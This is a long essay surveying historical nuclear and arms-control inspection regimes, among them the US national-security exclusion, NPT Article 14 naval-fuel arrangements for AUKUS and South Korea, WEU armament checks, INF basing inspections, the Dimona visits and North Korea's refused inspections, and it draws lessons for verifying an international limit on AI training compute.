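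The word "associated" widens the exclusion, even though "direct" might seem to narrow it. A warehouse with no secret equipment could be excluded if its delivery records would reveal something about a weapons laboratory.

The United States decides when to use the exclusion. The State Department analysis describes this as a decision for a federal agency, under the president's authority. *National security exclusion*, a Pentagon procurement rule, says that the protocol permits the United States "unilaterally to declare exclusions". The rule also requires reviews of both former and current activities. When a contractor has to report work under the protocol, the official managing the programme assesses the security risk. That official knows the secrets best but has the least reason to favour a visit. American officials plainly treat the clause as self-judging, though a tribunal might not, because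 it doesn't contain the words "it considers".

In the U.S. Code's *Protection of National Security Information and Activities*, Congress forbids officials to declare any current or former Defense or Energy Department site that matters directly to national security, or to let the IAEA inspect it under the protocol. Leaving a site out of the declaration is a bigger step than refusing a visit, because inspectors who are refused a visit still know where the site is. Since the United States does not have to declare excluded sites, the IAEA can't count them or judge whether the exclusions are reasonable.

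The law also covers environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces or collect air and soil to look for traces of nuclear work. Because traces drift, a sample from an open site could reveal what happens at a closed one nearby. The U.S. Code therefore requires an assurance that sampling over a wide area will not give the IAEA access to sites or information of direct national security significance, and it applies the exclusion to samples from single locations too. The ban on sending chemical samples abroad reflects a similar concern, but here the sample may reveal secrets from a neighbouring site rather than the one being sampled.

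### What other states had to accept

The protocols of states without nuclear weapons have no such exclusion. In the copy of Slovenia's protocol at Tax-Fin-Lex, a Slovenian legal site, the first article only links the protocol to the country's safeguards agreement. The preamble requires the IAEA to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets. A state without nuclear weapons can ask for managed access to keep weapons-related know-how from spreading, to maintain safety and physical protection, or to protect commercial information. These arrangements must not prevent the IAEA from doing what is needed to establish that the place has no undeclared nuclear activity. If the state cannot provide access to certain places, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in another way.

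A military base in Slovenia is therefore not automatically exempt from inspection, whereas an American base can be completely exempt. States accused of hiding weapons work have still kept inspectors out of military sites, but they had no clause like the American one to cite.

The difference is easier to defend than it looks. U.S. Code's *Findings* describes the American protocol as "completely voluntary", and the NPT doesn't forbid the United States to make nuclear weapons, so a secret uranium plant in Tennessee that inspectors missed would not be a violation. The United States took part mainly to encourage other countries to accept the protocol, and to reassure companies in Germany and Japan that their American competitors also had to deal with inspectors. A few visits to civil plants can achieve some of that.

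A limit on AI training would be different, because the United States has so much of the world's computing power that it would be among the first countries others wanted to check. American negotiators might still propose the same wording, since it has a long history and their agencies know how to apply it.

### How material leaves safeguards

The NPT prohibits nuclear explosives but not all military uses of nuclear energy. In the 1960s several governments, including those of Italy and the Netherlands, wanted to keep the option of nuclear-powered ships. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the standard safeguards agreement of the early 1970s, therefore covers nuclear material that a state wants to use in a permitted military activity. This paragraph usually becomes Article 14 in each country's own agreement.

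The state must first tell the IAEA about the activity and make clear that no earlier promise, such as one to the supplier, limits the material to peaceful use, and that nobody will use it for explosives while safeguards are off. The two then make an arrangement that suspends ordinary safeguards only while the material is in that activity. The arrangement identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances of the suspension. Throughout, the state keeps the IAEA informed of the material's total quantity and composition. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

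The IAEA must agree to each arrangement, but its agreement covers only matters such as timing and reporting. It may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity", so the IAEA has a say in how material leaves safeguards, but not in whether the submarine should be built or how its reactor works.

Canada might have been the first country to test the provision. In 1987 its government announced plans for ten to twelve nuclear-powered submarines, but it abandoned them two years later, largely because of the cost. No country had concluded an Article 14 arrangement as of November 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*.

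### Australia's submarines

In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a security partnership under which Australia would acquire conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. Australia is to buy American submarines from the early 2030s and later build its own. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) reports that the reactors for the Australian-built boats will arrive as complete, welded power units. The partners say that Australia will neither enrich uranium nor reprocess used fuel for the programme.

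American and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA considers 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, roughly enough for a first bomb if the uranium is highly enriched. Outside analysts estimate that one submarine reactor holds hundreds of kilograms of fuel, and even 200 kilograms would be eight times that amount. An American Virginia-class submarine's reactor is meant to run for about 33 years without refueling, and ordinary safeguards might not apply to it during that time.

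Diverting that uranium would still be very difficult. Someone would have to cut open a highly radioactive reactor and extract the fuel in a chemical plant that Australia doesn't have, and two allies would ask why the submarine was out of service. The more serious worry is that a less trustworthy state could follow the precedent, citing the same provision to remove highly enriched uranium from safeguards for a submarine it never finished and telling inspectors that the programme was secret.

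Australia has already given the IAEA a good deal of information. In March 2023 it submitted preliminary designs for the new facilities, and in May inspectors visited a naval base and the planned construction site. Inspectors have since taken environmental samples and studied satellite images. These activities mostly concern places that don't yet hold submarine fuel, so they are a fairly easy test of Australia's openness.

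Australia and the IAEA are discussing how long the arrangement will last and when safeguards will apply again. They also have to settle what the IAEA may verify before the material is transferred, "while protecting classified information", as the IAEA puts it. Australia must report the material's identity, expected quantity and composition before the transfer. Yet the United States classifies the detailed design of its naval reactors, and precise fuel figures would help a rival estimate a submarine's performance. An inspector might need to confirm that a sealed unit contains what Australia has declared without learning how it is arranged inside, a problem that also arises with nuclear warheads.

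The secrets in this case largely belong to the United States and the United Kingdom, but Australia has the duty to report. However willing Australia is to cooperate, it can meet its obligations only if its allies release enough information or it reaches an arrangement with the IAEA that requires less.

### China's objections and the replies

China has opposed the plan since 2021. It argues that transferring weapons-grade uranium from nuclear powers to a state without nuclear weapons is proliferation, and that Article 14 was never meant to cover it. It also objects to private negotiations between Australia and the IAEA's staff, and wants an intergovernmental process open to every member state.

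The AUKUS partners replied at the IAEA's Board of Governors on 10 September 2026. Their statement, the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), says the NPT permits transfers of nuclear material "at any enrichment level" if the material is not for weapons and the states meet their safeguards obligations. It says the treaty's drafters foresaw naval propulsion. It also accuses China of using the Board to promote "a political narrative" and says interference would weaken the IAEA's independence.

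Australia seems to have the better case on the text. Article 14 refers to permitted military activities without distinguishing between fuel a country makes and fuel an ally supplies. China has a stronger argument from the treaty's purpose, because the NPT was meant to limit the spread of weapons-grade material, but it would be hard to derive from that purpose a ban the drafters did not write. Several countries without a stake in the rivalry have worried about the same gap, including Indonesia, which proposed closer monitoring of naval fuel at the 2022 NPT review conference.

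China's complaint about procedure raises the question of who counts as "the Agency", whose agreement Article 14 requires. In 1978 Australia asked the IAEA's Director General how the provision would work, and learned that an arrangement would go to the Board. The current Director General, Rafael Grossi, has promised to send the finished arrangement there for "appropriate action", and the AUKUS partners say they support this. It is unclear from that phrase whether the Board would approve the text, could reject it, or would merely take note of it. Australia would probably have enough support to win a Board vote, which may explain why China prefers a process in which all member states must first agree.

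The AUKUS partners insist on confidential talks. The Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's November 2025 statement, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, cites "extensive precedent" for negotiating directly with individual states and rejects a single model for all naval programmes. Some secrecy is ordinary, since the IAEA does not publish the detailed arrangements for civil plants either. But no state has used Article 14 before, so others have no earlier arrangement to compare with this one.

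The partners also say that the IAEA will still be able to confirm that Australia has not diverted declared material, misused declared facilities or hidden any nuclear activity. Article 14 suspends the usual means of confirming that the submarine fuel has not been diverted, so the promise depends on the measures that replace them, some of which Australia would accept voluntarily. Outsiders cannot judge whether those measures are adequate until the Board receives the text.

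InDepthNews, which has published critical articles on the programme, said the three partners initially claimed the authority to set the standard themselves and relented only under international criticism. It also warned that the Australian and Brazilian cases would set precedents for countries such as Japan and South Korea. Another of its articles called an IAEA report on AUKUS "disappointing" because it dealt with procedure and gave little detail on the technical questions. The IAEA could reply that it was still negotiating those questions.

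America's allies have mostly supported Australia, though in different terms. Japan's *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (Kaifu, 2025) thanked the partners for their transparency and commitment to high non-proliferation standards. The European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2025) welcomed the information Australia had provided but only noted the talks on the arrangement.

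### South Korea joins the queue

The prediction about precedents soon came true when South Korea notified the IAEA in September 2026 that it wanted to begin consultations under Article 14 of its own safeguards agreement (The Korea Times, *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement*, 2026). The first technical meeting took place on 8 October. The United States had approved South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines in November 2025, and South Korea hopes to launch one in the mid-2030s.

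South Korea plans to use uranium enriched to no more than 20%, which is less dangerous than Australia's fuel because it would need further enrichment before anyone could make a practical bomb from it. However, South Korea intends to import the uranium and manufacture the fuel at home. Inspectors there would have to follow loose material through a factory, while inspectors in Australia would deal with only a few sealed units. The IAEA would have to take less on trust if safeguards continued until the finished fuel went into a submarine than if they stopped before the uranium entered the factory.

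At the Board on 18 November, China extended its objection to cover the South Korean case. According to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*, the Chinese ambassador, Li Song, said that the Board and all member states should decide how to monitor the fuel. VOA's Korean-language report adds that he wanted full discussion and agreement before matters went further. The State Department replied that the IAEA already has the authority to negotiate such arrangements.

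The United States has more influence over South Korea than the IAEA does, because it may have to approve or supply the fuel. A senior South Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that if the consultations went badly, the United States would neither trust South Korea nor provide the material. The official said the main challenge was letting the IAEA verify that nothing is missing while protecting military secrets. An ally that controls the fuel can make inspection a condition of the deal, much as a supplier of AI chips could.

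Brazil is also negotiating, for a submarine it is developing with its own nuclear technology. Australia's Permanent Mission in Vienna welcomed the talks and noted that they involve the regional inspectorate Brazil runs jointly with Argentina. Brazil's safeguards agreement provides for "special procedures" in place of the standard Article 14, so the regional inspectorate will have to operate alongside a military exception.

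As of early December 2026, none of the three countries had an arrangement. Technical talks with South Korea are to continue through 2027. Australia has the most pressing deadline because it expects its first submarine, along with the fuel, in the early 2030s.

### A substitute inspector, a closed site and borrowed material

At a data centre with 10,000 chips, 2,000 of them doing classified work, the three arrangements would give outsiders very different amounts of information. Under Euratom's model, inspectors from a group of allied states would check all 10,000 chips while an international inspectorate observed or took part. The host would reveal its secrets to fewer outsiders, but its rivals would have to accept some of its allies' findings. The Soviet Union's reaction in the 1960s suggests that rivals would demand at least a few measurements of their own. The model would also require allies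 to share secrets with one another, which Euratom avoided by not inspecting military work.

The American exclusion would protect the 2,000 chips best. The host would leave them out of its declaration, and the international inspectorate might never learn that they existed. This would be the worst of the three options for a limit on total computing power, because the declaration would give inspectors no sign that any chips were missing.

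Under an arrangement like Article 14, the host would report that 2,000 chips had gone into a permitted military activity and say when it expected them back. The other parties would know how many chips had been withdrawn and could argue about the number. But counting the chips on their return would not show whether the host had cheated, because a chip that has spent six months on a forbidden training run looks the same as one that has spent them forecasting the weather. Counting works better for uranium because a bomb-maker has to keep what he diverts, so inspectors should find less material than expected, even after allowing for what the reactor has burned.

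## Inspections inside alliances: Western Europe, American missile bases and Dimona

Euratom's inspectors kept away from military work, but its six founders already belonged to the Western European Union (WEU), a defence organisation that was supposed to inspect their weapons. They and Britain had created the WEU through protocols signed in October 1954, and had given it an Agency for the Control of Armaments. All seven belonged to NATO or were about to join it. Britain and the United States wanted West German troops to help defend Europe against the Soviet Union, but the French parliament had just rejected a plan to put German soldiers into a joint European army. The agency's main purpose was to reassure France that a rearmed Germany would stay within its arms limits.

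### The WEU agency's powers on paper

The protocols, which appear in NATO's *Documents relating to the revision and extension of the Brussels Treaty*, gave the agency's staff "free access on demand" to arms plants and depots and their accounts. Inspectors were to make spot checks at irregular intervals. Each member had to report the locations of its depots and arms factories, and yearly figures for heavy weapons such as tanks, missiles and large guns. If inspectors found a forbidden weapon or too large a stock, the agency had to tell the WEU Council, where the governments would decide what to do by majority vote, so the accused state had no veto.

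The drafters protected secrets by restricting what inspectors could examine and whom they could tell. Inspectors examined finished weapons and components, not manufacturing processes, and could not inspect civilian products. Western European Union's *Le contrôle des armements dans le cadre de l'Union de l'Europe occidentale* (1971), an information note, says that the agency's staff held the same security clearances as NATO's and that their reports never left the agency's premises. Vetting inspectors this way removed much of the usual worry about spies among allies, but rivals could not have done it.

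The protocols contained no general national-security exclusion, but the agency could work only in mainland Europe, so it could not inspect anything in Britain. It also had no right to visit forces and depots under NATO command, which NATO authorities inspected.

West Germany accepted limits that no other member did. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that it would not make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons on its territory. He also gave up making long-range and guided missiles, strategic bombers, warships above 3,000 tons and submarines above 350 tons. The Council could relax the limits on missiles, bombers and ships by a two-thirds vote if West Germany asked and NATO's commander recommended it. The ceiling on German forces came from an agreement that the governments had never published. According to a footnote in the Foreign Office's *Protocols to the Treaty signed at Brussels on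 March 17, 1948* (1955), German statements had confirmed a ceiling of 12 divisions and about 1,350 aircraft.

Adenauer's promise did not stop Germans from helping to build a bomb in a neighbouring country, as the historian Jenny Raflik points out in *Arms control*. In January 1957 the French and West German defence ministers signed a secret agreement to develop arms together, including nuclear ones, and Italy joined in a further agreement that November. Raflik notes that the WEU learned of the arrangement only afterwards. Charles de Gaulle ended the nuclear cooperation after he returned to power in 1958. A limit on AI training that applied only to chips on a state's own territory would leave a similar gap.

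### How Britain and France narrowed the inspections

West Germany caused less trouble than its allies had feared. It rearmed slowly and did not complete its twelve divisions until the end of 1963. Raflik shows that most of the agency's disputes came instead from the two countries that had wanted to watch Germany. Britain argued that its depots on the mainland were NATO facilities, which largely kept the agency out of them.

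French officials welcomed the agency's inspectors but set limits on their visit. In spring 1958 the agency held a trial inspection of French factories, for which ministry officials and managers had prepared in great detail. CVCE's *Armaments control*, a guide to the WEU archives, summarises the agency's report, which described relations as most friendly but attributed this to the agency's acceptance of the French limits. The agency wanted to make sure that the French would not declare areas secret and off limits once real inspections began.

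That December the head of the French defence staff argued that France did not have to declare all its fleet's missions, because it had commitments overseas. France also planned to withhold the names of customers for arms it exported outside Europe. But the inspectors caught some omissions. In 1970 they noticed that France had failed to declare Mirage jets built for Israel, which were still in France because of the French arms embargo.

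Nuclear weapons caused the longest dispute. Under the protocols, once a member began "effective production" of nuclear weapons on the mainland, the Council was to decide by majority vote how many that member could hold there. In practice this rule applied to France, because West Germany had renounced nuclear weapons and Britain did not make its own on the mainland. In April 1959, ten months before its first nuclear test, France opposed hiring a nuclear expert for the agency, although every other delegation wanted one. In 1962 a British minister confirmed that the agency still had no experts in nuclear weapons, according to Hansard's *Western European Union armaments control*.

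France told the WEU Council in 1961 that circumstances had changed since 1954 because the United States now kept nuclear weapons on the continent. The WEU could not control those weapons, France argued, so only French stocks would have a ceiling. Britain replied that the Council could also set limits for weapons made elsewhere. In 1963 Britain added that unequal terms were not discrimination, because the treaty balanced the interests of all its members.

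The French complaint of discrimination had some merit, since British bombs in Britain were exempt. But France had signed those terms, and West Germany was subject to harsher ones. France may have chosen the argument partly for convenience. In October 1962 its ambassador in London, Geoffroy Chodron de Courcel, suggested stressing discrimination because the other members were becoming less willing to accept the existing case for delay. Raflik attributes the French refusal to a belief that nuclear deterrence was purely a matter of national sovereignty, an objection that would have applied however fairly the WEU treated its members.

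The Council never set a ceiling, and France extended its refusal to equipment that carried nuclear weapons. In 1975 it refused inspectors' request to see Pluton, its new short-range missile. In a January 1979 note, summarised by CVCE, the agency said that France had breached the Council's position by opposing inspection of a unit with nuclear delivery systems. France had been declaring its Pluton units each year, and inspectors regularly saw similar equipment in other countries. The agency had asked about only the non-nuclear parts, but a launcher can reveal much about the weapon it carries.

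France faced few consequences for its refusal. The Times of London speculated in 1963 that West Germany might cite the French example to abandon its own obligations, but West Germany did not. In 1966 a British official drew up an internal list of seven French "sins" against the WEU. The other governments could have outvoted France in the Council, but they needed French cooperation on many other matters, and a vote could not have got inspectors into a missile base. In 1984 WEU ministers agreed to lift the remaining limits on West German conventional weapons, and the agency's checks on conventional forces soon ended.

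### The convention that would have opened private factories

Many arms factories belonged to private companies, which worried that inspectors might misuse their trade secrets. A company could not sue the agency, because international bodies have immunity from national courts, as the House of Lords heard in February 1960 (Hansard, 1960). The protocols had promised "due process of law" for private interests, and in December 1957 the seven governments signed a convention to provide it.

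The Western European Union's *Convention on the WEU Agency for the Control of Armaments* (1957) would have set up a tribunal of three judges, where companies could claim compensation from the WEU for damage and demand the return of documents that inspectors had wrongly taken. In exchange, if a company resisted inspection or seemed likely to, the agency could ask the tribunal's president for an order. National authorities would then have to ensure access, and none of them, "judicial or otherwise", could prevent it.

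Each state promised to pass laws to make the agency's checks enforceable. If a state had not done so by the agreed date, the rules that supported its own financial authorities, such as tax officials, would apply to the inspectors. National authorities would know of a visit in advance, and the regulations published in the Tractatenblad (1960), the Dutch treaty series, allowed them to warn the factory unless the agency's director asked them not to.

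None of this took effect, because all seven signatories had to ratify the convention first. Two years after the signing, none had done so. The WEU's secretary-general warned in *Agreements concluded in accordance with the Paris Protocols* (1959) that the agency could not carry out on-the-spot checks effectively until the tribunal was working. West Germany ratified in 1961, Belgium in 1962, the Netherlands in 1963 and Italy in 1966. The entry *Convention concerning measures to be taken by member States* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists no ratification by France.

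France may have been reluctant because no national authority could block the order, so an international judge could have opened a French arms plant over a ministry's objections. In public, France was more encouraging. In August 1963 it proposed a sentence in which the Council would stress how important it was for the convention to take effect, although France itself had not ratified it. Britain, which had ratified the convention, suggested deleting the sentence.

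Without the convention, the agency depended on visits that governments and companies had agreed to. In May 1960 a British member of parliament, William Warbey, asked whether the arrangement was "just a farce" if inspectors could not make surprise visits to private factories. The minister, David Ormsby-Gore, denied it (Hansard, 1960). By 1971 inspectors had made about 850 on-site checks in fifteen years, and national authorities had always known they were coming. The teams usually had three members, generally including a national of the country they were visiting.

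Years of agreed visits also changed what the agency expected, although it had been created to make spot checks. In 1975 its inspectors gave two French aerospace sites less than 24 hours' warning. The head of the agency's inspection division recommended avoiding this in future, because the companies had not had time to prepare their production figures.

Agreed visits were enough to confirm that a declared depot held the declared number of tanks, which are hard to hide in a week, but they were much weaker evidence that a chemical plant had never made a forbidden weapon. Raflik credits the agency with helping to restore trust between France and Germany. That seems fair, although NATO and the common market probably did more.

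### Soviet inspectors on American bases in Europe

On 8 December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required them to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty let each country inspect the other's missile sites. But many of the American missiles were in West Germany, Britain, Italy and Belgium, and the Netherlands had prepared a base to receive more.

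A treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not accepted them. The United States operated the missiles at Greenham Common in southern England and could promise to show them to Soviet officers, but only Britain could let those officers into the country, exempt them from arrest and allow their aircraft to land. If Britain had refused, the United States would have owed the Soviet Union an inspection it could not provide.

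The United States therefore signed a separate agreement with the five host states in Brussels on 11 December, three days after the main treaty. President Ronald Reagan told the Senate that the agreement confirmed the inspections called for in the treaty, according to FAS's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*. Under the U.S. Department of Defense text of the agreement, inspections "may take place on the territory" of the five countries and must follow the INF inspection protocol. The hosts thus accepted rules from a treaty they were not party to. The agreement took effect on 1 June 1988, the same day as the INF Treaty.

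The Soviet Union was not a party to the basing-country agreement, so it could not rely on that text alone against Britain or Italy. The five host countries therefore also exchanged diplomatic notes with the Soviet Union. East Germany and Czechoslovakia, which hosted Soviet missiles, made corresponding arrangements. Each superpower had a reason to keep its allies cooperative, because if the Netherlands had refused to admit inspectors to a base, East Germany might have done the same.

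The Soviet Union submitted a list of its inspectors in advance so that they could receive visas. For a short-notice inspection, it gave at least 16 hours' notice before a team of up to ten landed at an agreed airport in the host country. The United States had to pass the notice on to the host at once. The inspectors named the site only after landing, and their escorts then had nine hours to get them there. The inspection could last 24 hours and could be extended by eight.

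American escorts stayed with the team throughout its visit, and officials from the host state worked alongside them. The inspectors could look inside a building, vehicle or container only if it was large enough to hold a banned missile or certain related equipment, so they could not open a filing cabinet or a small electronics box. If the inspectors wanted a photograph, the escorts took it with an instant camera that produced a copy for each side. These limits worked because a missile is several metres long, but the most revealing object in a compute facility may be a small storage drive.

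The inspectors had most of the protections of diplomats. Local police could not arrest them or search their papers, and local courts could not try them. This immunity was the term that most clearly required the host states' agreement, because an American promise would not have bound an Italian judge. If an inspector broke the rules, the practical remedy was to send him home and keep him off later teams, so a host state had to accept that it might catch a spy and be unable to prosecute him.

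The treaty also limited each ally's share of the inspections. In each of the first three years, the Soviet Union could make 20 short-notice inspections, but no more than half of them in any one host country. Each superpower also kept permanent monitors at one missile plant in the other's country, which required no ally's consent.

The allies did keep some weapons out of the treaty, including British and French nuclear missiles. West Germany owned 72 Pershing IA missiles, for which the United States held the warheads. The United States would not negotiate over an ally's weapons, and the Soviet Union objected. In August 1987, Chancellor Helmut Kohl offered to scrap the missiles once the superpowers had destroyed theirs. His offer removed this obstacle to the treaty without giving Soviet inspectors any right to visit German units.

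No host state refused an inspection, so the case doesn't show what the consequences of a refusal would have been. By the end of May 1991 the two superpowers had eliminated 2,692 missiles, according to *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, a history of the agreement. That month an American and a Soviet officer signed the report on the last of 654 Soviet SS-20s, as shown on the cover of Joseph Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, a history of the American inspection agency.

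The hosts had good reasons to cooperate. The missiles had brought huge protests to their cities, and the inspections would help to get the missiles removed. The secrets at the bases were mostly American, and the United States had already agreed to show them. A foreign-owned data centre on allied soil might differ in both respects, because it would go on working after the inspectors left and might contain secrets from both countries. The same legal method would still be available. A compute treaty could require each party, before the treaty takes effect, to obtain written consent from any state that hosts its facilities.

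### Kennedy's demands over Dimona

The United States had no legal right to enter the reactor that Israel built with French help near Dimona, in the Negev desert. It had not supplied the reactor, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not yet exist. American intelligence identified the project only in 1960, when construction was well advanced. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion said that it was for peaceful purposes. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that publishes declassified records, notes that Israel had broken no international law or agreement, and calls the demands that President John F. Kennedy later made "unprecedented".

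Israel was not a treaty ally, but it wanted American weapons and a security guarantee, which gave the United States political leverage. Kennedy asked for visits to Dimona by American scientists soon after he took office, and the first took place in May 1961. A second team went in September 1962 and saw the reactor for less than an hour, at the end of what its hosts had presented as a sightseeing trip. Cohen and Burr's *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* describes both visits as "stage-managed".

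Kennedy then sought stricter terms, and on 2 April 1963 his ambassador, Walworth Barbour, requested two visits a year with full access, starting in May. American officials expected a reactor of this size to keep its fuel for about two years if it was used for peaceful research, but only about six months if it was used to make plutonium for weapons, so an annual visit could miss a whole load of fuel.

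Ben-Gurion replied on 27 May, after a further letter from Kennedy. He agreed to annual visits "such as have already taken place", beginning in late 1963 or early 1964, according to a State Department memorandum in the Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*. He thus rejected the frequency Kennedy had requested, and his reference to earlier visits implied that access would remain as limited as before. Kennedy prepared a tougher reply in mid-June, but Ben-Gurion resigned before Barbour could deliver it.

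The new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, received the demands less than ten days after taking office. Kennedy warned him that American support for Israel "could be seriously jeopardized" if the United States could not get reliable information about Dimona. He wanted scientists to visit that summer, again in June 1964 and every six months after that. He also wanted them to have enough time at the site and access to every part of it, including any plant for making fuel or separating plutonium.

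Eshkol reluctantly agreed after seven weeks and tense consultations in his government, according to the National Security Archive. He offered a visit towards the end of 1963 and expressed confidence that the two countries could settle the later dates, but he did not firmly commit to a six-month schedule. Kennedy accepted this in August, and his government treated it as agreement, but he died before the next team arrived.

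The two leaders also disagreed about who could learn the results. Kennedy wanted to tell Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, that Dimona was peaceful, because Egypt might otherwise seek its own bomb or attack the site. Eshkol asked him not to share the findings for the time being. Kennedy complied in his reply of 26 August, published in the Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*, but argued that reassuring the neighbours would make Israel safer. An inspection by a friendly government can be less intrusive than one by an international body, but it may not reassure anyone else if the findings stay secret.

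### What the visitors did not see

American teams visited Dimona once a year from 1964 to 1969. Each visit lasted about a day and usually fell on a Saturday, when most of the staff were at home. The Israelis chose the route, and they called the Americans guests to avoid admitting that Israel had accepted inspection. The visitors could ask questions and walk through the buildings they were shown, but they had no legal basis to insist on more.

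The visitors to Dimona looked for a plant that could separate plutonium from used fuel, because a reactor alone cannot supply a bomb. Their hosts controlled where they could go, and they did not find the underground plant where Israel would do this work. Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, described the plant to a British newspaper in 1986, and later accounts say that the staff hid its lifts behind false walls.

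The teams of 1964 and 1965 saw no sign of a separation plant and concluded that Israel was not about to make weapons at the site, though they recommended further visits because the reactor could produce plutonium. Their conclusion was honest but based on false information. The National Security Archive's *Duplicity and Self-Deception* finds that most officials under President Lyndon Johnson wrongly believed Israel had no plans to produce plutonium for weapons.

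Some Americans did suspect the truth, including Robert Webber, the science attaché at the embassy in Tel Aviv. In January 1965 Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, told diplomats there that he was nearly certain Israel had begun a weapons project. He based this on conversations with Israelis rather than an inspection. The visits may have made such warnings easier to dismiss, because an official who wanted to avoid a quarrel could point to a recent report by experts.

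Historians generally believe that Israel assembled its first crude nuclear devices in the days before the June 1967 war. An American team had toured Dimona that April.

The last American team to inspect Dimona, in July 1969, complained that the limits on its visit prevented it from ruling out weapons work. By then the Non-Proliferation Treaty was open for signature, and officials under President Richard Nixon were debating whether to withhold Phantom fighter jets until Israel gave firmer assurances. Nixon decided not to withhold them. He met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone on 26 September 1969, and neither government has released a record of what they agreed. Later documents suggest they agreed that Israel would neither test nor announce a nuclear weapon, and that the United States would stop pressing it to sign the treaty.

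The visits ended after that meeting. Their only basis was political pressure from successive presidents, so Nixon could drop them without amending a treaty or explaining himself to other governments. Israel had kept the American support that Kennedy threatened to withdraw in 1963, and the first Phantoms had arrived earlier that September.

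## Military sites closed to inspectors: North Korea and Iran

North Korea and Iran had both joined the NPT as states without nuclear weapons and had signed safeguards agreements with the IAEA, so inspectors there had treaty rights that the Americans who toured Dimona lacked. Both governments still kept inspectors out of particular places, saying these were military sites. In November 2026 Iran was also refusing access to nuclear facilities that Israel and the United States had bombed.

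### Plutonium and waste that did not match

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The next month it declared its nuclear material, including a small quantity of plutonium. It said it had extracted the plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990, at a nearly finished plant at its Yongbyon nuclear centre.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste left over from extracting it. Such waste retains traces of plutonium, which should have the same mix of isotopes as the product if both came from the same fuel. The amount of americium in a plutonium sample also indicates how long ago someone purified the plutonium, because extraction removes americium and one plutonium isotope then slowly decays into more of it.

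From July 1992, the IAEA's results contradicted North Korea's declaration. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium did not match either the declared history of the fuel or the waste. In a briefing to the UN Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), Director General Hans Blix compared the plutonium and waste to two gloves that don't match. There had to be other plutonium that North Korea had not declared and other waste that it had not shown. The samples also suggested several extractions, not one, but the IAEA could not tell from them whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams, too little for a weapon, or kilograms.

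The waste was a better target for inspectors than the plutonium itself. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but that extracting each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste.

### Two sites and some satellite pictures

In September 1992 North Korea let two IAEA officials into a building near the extraction plant. Their hosts said it had one storey, and the officials saw military equipment inside but nothing nuclear. Satellite pictures taken during construction later revealed a lower floor that landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures showed workers covering a second site with earth, removing its road and planting trees. Its layout resembled a waste store near Baghdad that inspectors already knew. The pictures came from American intelligence, although Blix said only that the information came from "a third party".

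Blix first asked for an informal visit, because North Korea had earlier invited officials to see any site they liked. In January 1993 North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme, and that the IAEA had relied on information from a third party. On 9 February Blix formally requested a special inspection, which the safeguards agreement allows when a state's own information is inadequate. The IAEA had never used this procedure for an undeclared site.

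In a closed session later that month, IAEA staff showed the agency's Board of Governors the sample results and the pictures. On 25 February the Board decided without a vote that access was "essential and urgent" and gave Blix one month to report back. He proposed that a team arrive in Pyongyang on 16 March.

The pictures let governments judge the evidence for themselves, but they also supported North Korea's claim that the inspectors were working from American intelligence. In a statement of 12 March, reproduced in the IAEA report, North Korea said the United States had fabricated the information and that accepting the inspection would "legitimize the espionage acts by the United States". It predicted demands for "one military site today and another tomorrow" and complained that nobody was inspecting American bases in South Korea.

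North Korea's fear of a precedent had some basis. The Korean War had ended only in an armistice, and American and South Korean forces were holding a large exercise that month. But the suspicion had begun with North Korea's own samples, before the IAEA saw the American pictures. If the Americans had invented a waste store, a few soil samples would have disproved the claim.

### No exemption for being military

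Blix replied that the IAEA had no interest in the military side of either site. But neither calling a site military nor moving military equipment into it could exempt it from inspection if inspectors had good reason to think it held nuclear material or waste.

The text supports him, because the NPT's safeguards requirement covers a state's whole territory and North Korea's agreement contained no exception for bases. The agreement did include the standard provision for withdrawing nuclear material for permitted military uses, but North Korea had not invoked it and had no advance exclusion like the American one. A base without nuclear material is outside the inspectors' remit, but the host state's word alone cannot establish that a base has none.

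The IAEA still could not enter the building without North Korea's cooperation. Under Article 77 of the agreement, inspectors get access to additional places "in agreement with" the state, and disputes normally go to arbitration. But under Article 18, if the Board decides that an action is essential and urgent for verification, it can call on the state to take it at once, whatever the stage of the dispute. The Board did so, and North Korea breached the agreement by continuing to refuse. The Board could then report the breach to the Security Council.

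Blix also offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets, as long as inspectors could take samples. North Korea did not accept. This considerably weakens its security argument, because a government that wanted only to protect the equipment upstairs could have covered or moved it.

### How North Korea kept the sites closed

On 10 March 1993, North Korea said it could not consider receiving the team because the military exercise had put the country in a "state of semi war". Blix answered that this did not suspend the agreement. Two days later North Korea announced it was leaving the NPT, which requires three months' notice. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty.

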